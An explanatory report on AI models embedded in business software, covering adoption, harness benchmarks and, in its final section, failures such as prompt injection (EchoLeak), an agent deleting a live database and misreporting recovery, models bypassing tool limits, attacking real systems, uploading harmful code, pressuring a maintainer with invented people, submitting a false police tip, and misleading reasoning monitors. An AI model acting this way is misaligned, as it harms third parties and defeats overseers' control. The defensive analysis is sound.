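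Nine in ten of those executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. This fits the early part of a J-curve, but they would say the same if AI weren't very useful to them. The two explanations are hard to distinguish until productivity rises, and for some adopters it never does. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of electronic medical records in which hospitals near many health technology workers cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had much higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

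The internet spread unevenly for similar reasons. In a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, also discussed by Agrawal and colleagues, email and web browsing were somewhat more common outside the big cities, while advanced systems for running a company's operations were more common inside them, where expertise was easier to find. Adding a model to a program that staff already use is more like adding email. The customer has to change little, so this kind of use should spread sooner than uses that require a firm to reorganize its work.

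### What could happen to the host software

People debating whether AI will "replace software" often mix up three outcomes. A model may work inside the program, as when the shop's support program sorts complaints. An agent may operate the program through its functions or its screen, so that staff talk to the agent and rarely open the program themselves. Or AI may replace the program altogether, so that the shop cancels its subscription.

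| | Where staff work | Where the records and rules are kept | What happens to the software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inside the program | In the program | In the program | It keeps its users and may charge more |
| AI operating the program | In an assistant | In the program | It keeps the customer but may lose paying users |
| AI replacing the program | In an assistant or a new program | Somewhere else | It loses the customer |

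The best reason to expect AI to stay inside existing software, or at least to keep using it, is that much of what a business pays for in software has little to do with intelligence. The support program holds ten years of complaints, records who may approve a refund above £20, and keeps the payment history that a tax inspector may ask to see. A better model doesn't supply any of this. To replace the program, the shop would have to move the records without losing any, set up the permissions again, and find the unwritten rules, such as an exception a manager once agreed for one large customer. The OECD lists difficulty integrating AI into existing systems among the obstacles firms face, according to IT-Online. Many firms would probably prefer to leave that integration to their current supplier.

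Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect that last process to take decades, as it did with electricity, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, companies that make host software will have years to incorporate each new model. Some existing programs could still miss out on new customers, because a new business has no old records to move and can choose an AI-based product on its first day.

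Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that advanced AI would more likely be many services, each with a limited task, than a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. The Decisions API fits that description well. But Drexler's services don't have to be part of existing programs, and one of those he described develops new services. His account therefore supports the idea of AI as a component, but it doesn't show that today's host programs will survive.

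### The case for replacement

Shops rent support programs largely because writing one used to be expensive, and coding agents have made it much cheaper. Suppose a shop pays £12,000 a year for its program and an agent can write a replacement for £2,000. Moving the records costs £6,000 in staff time. Upkeep takes a developer half a day a week at £300 a day, which comes to £7,800 a year. The replacement costs the shop £3,800 more than renting in the first year and saves it £4,200 a year after that. If agents do most of the upkeep and its cost falls to £2,000 a year, the shop saves £2,000 in the first year and £10,000 in each later year.

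Cheap code is therefore only part of the argument for replacement. Upkeep also has to become cheap, and the shop has to accept having no supplier to call when the program pays 500 refunds twice. A large company with its own engineers may accept this more readily than a shop with none.

The shop could also try to replace its support program with an agent that has its returns policy, a database and access to its payment account. It would still need something outside the model to enforce the refund limit, prevent double payments and record who approved what. Once the developers had added those checks, they would have built most of a new support program, though the old supplier would still have lost a customer.

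Giving AI agents access to existing software may also make it easier for customers to switch to another product. If a support program has an MCP server that lets an agent read every complaint, the agent can, in effect, copy the records into a competitor's product. Suppliers can limit such access, but customers who want to use outside agents may then choose a more open program.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives some idea of how quickly agents are learning to do whole jobs. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

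Such an increase can change what it makes sense to buy. Suppose a freelancer charges £500 for a project, an agent's attempt costs £20, and checking the result costs £60. A client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails pays an average of £80 plus £500 times the chance of failure. At a 2.5% success rate, the average is about £568, which is more than the freelancer alone would cost. At 41.3%, it is about £374, a saving of a quarter. At these prices, the agent is worth trying if it succeeds more than 16% of the time.

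The index measures how well agents can replace a person's work, not whether they can replace a program. An agent that edits a video may use the same editing software as the freelancer. Freelance projects also usually start with a brief and end with a finished file, whereas a support program has to keep correct records for years while many people use it. The results are strong evidence that agents can do more than help with small steps, but much weaker evidence about whether a company could safely give up its payroll system.

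### Share prices and paying users

Shares in software companies fell sharply in early 2026, as investors worried that AI agents would do work that businesses had been buying software to do. A share price reflects expectations about many future years, so the fall doesn't show that customers were leaving. The companies' results since then are slow to show whether customers are leaving, because businesses often sign contracts for a year or more. A supplier that charges extra for AI can also report growing revenue while fewer people use its program.

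Software companies often charge for each user, so their revenue can fall sharply even if they keep every customer. Suppose 20 of the shop's staff each have a £50 monthly account for the support program. If an agent takes over the work of 12 of them, the supplier's revenue from the shop falls from £1,000 a month to £400, though the program still holds every complaint and issues every refund. Investors could therefore be right about the shares even if AI replaces very little software. The supplier could try to recover the money by charging for each complaint it resolves or for each agent that connects.

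Over the next few years, it seems most likely that agents will increasingly operate the programs that keep important records or move money, while people open them less. The records and checks have to exist somewhere, and moving them is risky. Programs that hold little data and mainly offer a convenient screen are at much greater risk of being replaced. The shop could immediately stop paying for a tool that turns spreadsheets into charts, because an agent can draw the charts and there are no records to move.

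## How much of a product's ability comes from the software around the model?

Many competing AI products now rent the same few models, so the software around the model, called the harness, accounts for much of the difference between them. Some people who build agents think the harness now matters as much as the model, while others expect better models to make elaborate harnesses unnecessary.

The first view draws heavily on *SWE-agent* (2024), which raised a model's score at repairing software by redesigning the commands the model used to read and edit files. Guo and colleagues argue that the harness (the software around the model), as well as the model itself, limits performance on long tasks, because it controls what the model sees and whether anything catches its mistakes. Companies also advertise the quality of their harnesses. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, claimed that its harness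 scored 2.4 percentage points higher than Claude Code when both used the same GLM model.

Supporters of the second view can point out that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model itself, as Guo and colleagues describe. A harness that prompts the model to test its work adds little if the model already does so. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* ran one model in 35 consecutive releases of a coding harness and found no significant gain in score, though token use nearly doubled.

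### Swapping one part at a time

If Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex, either the model or the harness could be responsible. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) raises this problem about many studies of coding agents. Researchers can separate the two effects by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness. If the harness matters as much as the model, changing either one should change the score by a similar amount. If better models make harnesses unnecessary, the gaps between harnesses should shrink as models improve.

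The researchers also need to know how much the score varies when they change nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't eliminate this variation, because small differences in computation still made runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text.

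Scores on single tasks vary far more between runs than average scores do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. An average can hide this variation. Six runs of *SWE-agent* each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but together they solved 32.7%.

Small improvements take many runs to confirm. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

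### Seven models in three harnesses

In October 2026, Liu and Han made all three comparisons in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They tested three harnesses that programmers use daily. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic summaries when the history grows too long. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source programs. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts.

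The table gives the average share of the 45 hardest tasks that each pairing passed, leaving out a few attempts lost to technical faults. Each task would take a programmer more than an hour. Most pairings ran at least twice with nothing changed, and two runs of the same pairing differed by as many as three tasks.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |
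| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

Averaged over all seven models, the three harnesses scored within 1.5 points of each other. Each came first on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, which is made by the same company, than in the other two. The models differed far more than the harnesses. In Claude Code, the weakest model passed 23% of the tasks and the strongest passed 81%, though a company choosing between two good models would see a much smaller difference.

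Changing the harness, the software around the model, altered the result on 13% of these tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as running the agent again with no changes, while changing the model altered the result on 26%.

Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, they could be reasonably confident that any difference was under 5 points. A single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that disappeared when the researchers combined the runs.

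A few pairings did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably because of how it handled replies that reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, but their scores were less than 2 points apart on the easier ones.

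Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was only 8%. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because each step resends the history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it is the simplest harness.

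Liu and Han compared three mature products, mostly on one kind of work. Their results are good evidence that switching between decent coding harnesses rarely changes the score much, but they provide no evidence that a badly built one would do as well.

Tests of office work also suggest that the model affects scores more than the harness does. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to turn professional projects into tasks for agents in *Agents' Last Exam*. Liu and Han calculate from its results that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Twelve scores will usually span a wider range than five, but if harnesses and models varied equally, the range for models would be only about 1.4 times as wide, and it was 3.4 times as wide. Most of these scores came from single runs.

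*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) ran three harnesses three times each on 100 investment banking tasks. Average scores differed between harnesses by 0.3 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 took about 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode, where it scored slightly higher.

### Why some studies find much larger gaps

Chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst of several harnesses. If two identical runs give different results on a share *f* of *N* tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √(*f*/*N*). With Liu and Han's figures of 13% and 45 tasks, that is 5.4 points. If researchers ran seven equally good harnesses once each on those tasks, the expected gap between the best and worst scores would be about 10 points. Testing more harnesses would widen the expected gap.

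Poor connections between a harness and a test can do more damage. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran the harness OpenClaw with the same model in two ways. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, a format in which one wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches couldn't be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and ordinary software produced the patch, which raised the score to 71.2%. Liu and Han quote slightly different figures, 19.1% and 73.4%. Researchers who connected one harness well and another badly could easily mistake the resulting gap in scores for a difference in the quality of the harnesses.

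A comparison can also be distorted if the test environment contains the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that many environments still included a later version of the program in which the fault was already fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower once they removed it. A harness with better search tools might have scored higher because it helped the model find the answer.

Some large gaps remain after these corrections. Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses on 350 tasks, using the full adapter and running each pairing of harness and model three times. By the formula above, chance should produce a gap of only about 2 points, but the highest and lowest scores were 24.3 points apart on one model and 10.2 apart on each of the other two. GenericAgent scored lowest on all three models. It is designed to use few tokens, and it cost much less than the leader, so part of the gap is a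 choice between price and quality. Hermes Agent scored highest on all three models, whereas no harness in Liu and Han's study led on every model, but it beat OpenClaw by only 1.9 points each time.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, running each task once per combination. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points, and chance could explain perhaps 4 of those points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points, partly because it handled Goose's tools badly.

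Harness-Bench also offers some of the best evidence that stronger models depend less on the software around them. Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. But even the highest scorer, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9 percentage points in the share of tasks it completed perfectly.

### When the better model depends on the harness

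Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that strong models can still vary greatly. They ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. These are the results for two of the models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
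| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Someone testing both models would probably pick Claude if they used only OpenHands, but would certainly pick GPT if they used PI. Claude led by five tasks in OpenHands, but Li and colleagues scored each task only once, so a rerun could erase that lead. GPT's 19-task lead in PI is much too large for a rerun to erase. The harness clearly changed the comparison, even if Claude isn't really better in OpenHands.

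Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one part depends on the other. Li and colleagues traced some of it to small design choices. PI lets a command run indefinitely unless the model sets a time limit. GPT set one on most of its commands, but 34 runs in PI, across models and two of the test sets, hung on their final command. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, only one of which scored above zero. Of the 55, 48 were by Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an edit.

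A vendor's own harness wasn't always the best one for its model. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three test sets, but GPT never did best in OpenAI's Codex. A higher cost didn't guarantee a better result either. GPT cost $4.66 per command-line task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

Training a model in one harness can make it perform better there than in others. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in the R2E-Gym harness. It scored 34.4% there and 31.4% in a simple harness that was new to it. Another model, Devstral-2, scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym and 63.5% in the simple harness. Each score is an average of ten runs, and Devstral-2's gap of almost 29 points is too large to be due to chance. A buyer who saw only the R2E-Gym scores would think the two models were about equally good.

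The pattern also appears in scientific work. In *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), switching from Codex to Claude Code raised one model's score by 14.1 points and lowered another's by 15.5.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates solving a task from finishing properly, which means returning an answer that the next program can use. The best harness for one wasn't always the best for the other. This matters for augmented software because the shop's program can detect a missing answer much more easily than a wrong one in the right format.

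### What the host software adds

Most of these tests give every harness the same files and permissions, so they leave out much of what a real product gets from its host software, such as private data. A much weaker model that can see a shop's orders can look up whether a customer bought a kettle, which even the best model can't work out without them. In BankerToolBench, agents' scores rose significantly when bankers added the definitions, conventions and formatting rules that an experienced colleague would know. The test still leaves out a bank's internal templates and records of past deals, which a product inside the bank could use.

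The host software also gives the model authority to act. Suppose the shop's model judges 95% of refunds correctly, and 60% of refunds fall below the £20 limit for automatic payment. The program then handles 57% of refunds correctly without staff. A model that is right 99% of the time would increase this share only to about 59%. Keeping the old model but raising the limit to £200, which covers 98% of refunds, would increase the share to 93%. The program would also make more wrong decisions, up from 3% of all refunds to almost 5%, and some would involve much larger sums.

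Exact checking can improve results without a better model. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is the clearest example. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and a confident explanation in English doesn't affect the result.

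A harness with the proof checker Lean can run a model many times and keep only a proof that passes. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the system will find a correct proof within a hundred attempts 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). Without a checker, the user would have to find the correct proofs, about five in a hundred. Lean can't help with a theorem that the model has no chance of proving.

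A checker can select a correct solution only if the model produces one. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five runs, so a perfect checker could have raised its result to 52.9%. If every task had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved about 88%. The actual figure was lower because many tasks were too hard for the model. Software tests are also weaker checks than Lean, since a program can pass every test and still contain a fault.

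Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, Lean will accept a proof of the theorem even though it applies to no numbers. The harness must also reject proofs that contain placeholders or extra assumptions. Most business software, like the shop's, can check only part of an answer this strictly.

### What a score predicts in another harness

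A large difference between models usually carries over to another harness. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses and second in the other. The two small models that the researchers ran on their own computers came last in six of the seven. Most of the models in the middle were only a few points apart, and their order changed from one harness to the next. A buyer can therefore use a public score to rule out weak models, but a 3-point lead in someone else's harness is a poor reason to choose one good model over another.

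The score is an even weaker guide to cost, and it doesn't show how a harness will affect safety. It also leaves out the customer's data, permissions and checks. Even Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index came from one configuration, and the same model might score higher or lower with a different harness.

The shop can get a better answer by running two models in its own harness on old complaints with known outcomes. If only one of the two models is right on 10% of complaints, the shop needs about 2,000 complaints to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in accuracy. It has a million complaints on file, so the main expense would be checking that the recorded outcomes are correct.

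## What goes wrong when a model is connected to other software?

The shop can test a model on old complaints to find out how often it misjudges an honest customer. Other failures come from the connection between the model and the rest of the program. For example, a stranger's message may contain instructions written for the model, or the model's database account may let it delete every order. Engineers have at least a partial remedy for each kind of failure, and they used most of these remedies long before language models existed.

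### Outside text taken as an instruction

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing text meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could pick up that email along with the company's private documents, and the text could make Copilot pass private information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

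Security engineers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*, and many compare it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection works when a program pastes text from a web form into a query and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the query and the form text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

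A language model has no such separation, because the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the complaint as data, and model makers can train a model to give the developers' instructions priority, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

Newer models resist these attacks better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October. But an attacker can keep trying. If a model ignores 99% of hostile messages, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), assuming the attempts are independent. If the model ignores 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker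 will probably need practice and the failures may give early warning.

He also recommends limits that don't depend on the model. One, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more authority than that person. In the shop, a model that has read a complaint could look up that customer's orders and request a refund, but it couldn't approve one. An instruction hidden in the complaint to pay at once would achieve no more than an ordinary refund request.

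This rule is a minor restriction for the shop, because its program already checks refunds in ordinary code. It would restrict an office assistant like Copilot much more. People use Copilot partly because it can read a supplier's email and the company's own files together, but under a strict version of the rule it would lose access to the files as soon as it opened the email.

The rule also doesn't protect the model's answer. David C describes a recruiter's program that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can hide text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and may get a better score even if the model has no tools. He thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

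### More authority than the task needs

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from instructions in English. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

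The agent was at fault for ignoring a clear instruction. But the instruction was only text in the agent's context, and the database ran the command because the agent's account had permission to issue it. If the agent had had access only to a test copy, Lemkin would have lost only that copy.

Narrow permissions are the usual remedy. The shop's developers can give the support agent its own database account and grant it very little:

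```
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON complaints TO support_agent;
```

With this account, the agent can read orders and complaints, and can add complaints. If it sends a command to delete a table, the database rejects it, regardless of what the model has read or decided. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend keeping authorization outside the model in this way for all tool use.

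Someone has to work out which permissions each task needs and update them when the task changes. An agent with too few permissions gets stuck, and a busy developer may then be tempted to grant it everything. An agent can also misuse the permissions it has. If a shop lets its agent correct delivery addresses, for example, one bad command could overwrite the address on every order.

Limiting one tool may also leave a model another way to do the same thing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tool restricted the length of addresses, partly to prevent injection attacks. Permissions set in the database are stronger than limits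 in a single tool because they apply however the agent's command arrives.

Backups make some mistakes reversible. If the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, spread evenly, and copies its database every hour, restoring the last copy loses about 21 orders on average and 42 at worst. More frequent copies lose less but cost more to make and store. The shop must also keep them where the agent's account can't delete them. Backups can't undo sending an email or revealing a customer's address to a stranger.

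Before the agent takes an action that the shop can't undo, a person can confirm it. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest letting software carry out low-risk actions automatically, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence on screen, and requiring a separate check for high-risk ones. If the agent makes 500 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, confirming all of them would take almost three hours a day. If only two of the 500 are wrong, the reviewer will probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review exists only in name if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to object.

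### A wrong answer that later code accepts as fact

A model's guess can look like a fact once it is in a database. Suppose the shop's model gives a 60% chance that a kettle arrived cracked, and the program ticks a box marked "damaged". The next program receives only the tick, so it adds the kettle to Friday's claim against the maker, and a quarterly report counts it among the faulty products. Kasneci and Kasneci call this loss of doubt *uncertainty laundering*, and it is one way an early error can pass through every later step.

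Anthropic found a more serious example in its own monitoring software. In a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, although they were real. Anthropic later tested monitors that read such reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident, because they accepted the model's description and concluded that its actions weren't causing real harm. The monitors caught the other incidents Anthropic was investigating.

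The company's cybersecurity classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests and actions, worked better when they scored the model's actions without its explanation. Scored this way, more than 40% of the steps in each of the three main incidents were flagged, and one flag is enough to end a session.

The remedy is to check important claims against something the model didn't write. In the shop, that could be a courier's record or a photograph that staff have looked at. The program can also store the model's 60% beside the tick and bill the kettle maker only when that figure is at least 90%. It can also hold each refund for a day so that staff have time to cancel any they find to be wrong.

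All these checks slow down correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Anthropic doesn't use its classifiers during cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the work. Customers with cracked kettles would wait another day for their money. Some errors would still get through, because nobody may notice a wrong refund within a day, and the shop may have no independent record of a hairline crack.

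### A model that changes when the product doesn't

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran exactly as the model returned them fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often put formatting marks around its code. A chat window uses these marks to display the code neatly, but they cause an error if a program tries to run the whole reply. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse at programming, but a product that ran GPT-4's code directly could have broken in June even if its developers had changed nothing.

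Developers can avoid much of this by *pinning* a version, which means requesting a dated release of the model instead of the newest one. The shop's product then keeps the same model until the developers have tested another. Meanwhile, they miss the newer model's improvements, including better resistance to hostile text. Pinning only delays the change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

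A pinned model can still behave differently if the supplier changes the software around it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the help the model gave to some AI researchers and developers. Fortune (2026) reported that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. After criticism, Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits and made them visible, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see this each time.

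Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A developer who tested 1,000 ordinary requests chosen at random would have had a 74% chance of including no affected requests (0.9997<sup>1000</sup>). The limits would hardly matter to a retailer, but they could matter a great deal to a company whose product helps people do AI research.

The shop can detect changes that pinning doesn't prevent by sending the same 200 old complaints to its supplier every night and comparing the answers. If about six answers normally differ from the night before by chance, and 20 differ one morning, something has probably changed. This test costs very little, but it can't detect a change that affects only complaints unlike those 200. Somebody also has to decide what to do when too many answers differ. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old behaviour, the only choices may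 be to rewrite the harness or switch off the feature.

### Surroundings that differ from what the testers assumed

To measure how well its models can attack computers, Anthropic asks them to find a secret piece of text, called a flag, on a practice network. In four incidents it disclosed in 2026, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems.

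| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, then used a password leaked from a security company to reach its database | Repeatedly called them a simulation |
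| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Called them a copy of the internet, then realised they were real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | Treated the machines as part of the exercise |

Anthropic changed its view of the cause after a longer investigation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents and described them as closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than of the models. In September, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they had not acted as Anthropic wants them to. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this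 could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers edited what the model could see at points in the original record, then restarted it from there. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the record without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't while it was pursuing the flag.

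Anthropic also tested several models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right that this version was a simulation. Still, they all faced the same kind of exercise, so much of the difference must come from the models.

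In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started this attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. It continued even when the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

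Both the misconfiguration and the models' conduct caused the four incidents. Anthropic believes none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated, while a better-behaved model would have stopped at the first real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when it couldn't reach its target, and tried seven more times later, but the harness gave it no working way to stop.

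The case Anthropic reported in October was less serious and resulted more from the set-up. In July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form for tips, claiming that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe any suspect.

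The model invented evidence about a real killing and sent it to the police. Search Engine Journal reports that its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

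Other October cases also resulted from wrong assumptions about a web page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. A shop's agent could easily make the same mistake if the shop tested it on the kettle maker's real returns website.

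The usual safeguard is network isolation. The test computer can reach only the machines the testers have listed, so a model that wrongly treats its environment as a simulation can't harm anyone outside. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also dropped some public tests and took others offline. Public tests of web search normally use the live internet, so isolation makes it harder to compare different companies' models. To test in isolation, the shop would need to build a copy of the kettle maker's website and update it whenever the original changed.

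Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find any of them until July. A simple script would catch an open connection like this one by trying to reach an outside address before each test and cancelling the test if it gets through. But isolation protects only the test, and the finished product usually has to reach real customers and payment systems. There the shop has to rely on permissions, confirmation and the other software's own restrictions.

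### What host software can refuse

The police website stopped the false tip without any special defence against AI. Police told Fortune that the site's records show it marked the message as spam and never forwarded it (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). PyPI's security systems also removed Mythos 5's package automatically, but only after it had been available for about an hour and 15 real systems had installed and run it.

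Some hosts allowed access they should have refused. One state agency charged for direct access to a database, but its public dashboard gave every visitor a token, a kind of digital pass, that also worked on the database. Mythos 5 used one to query the database without paying. People using only the dashboard's buttons would probably never have discovered this, but an agent can read the code behind a page as easily as the page itself. The agency could prevent this by having the database check what each token allows.

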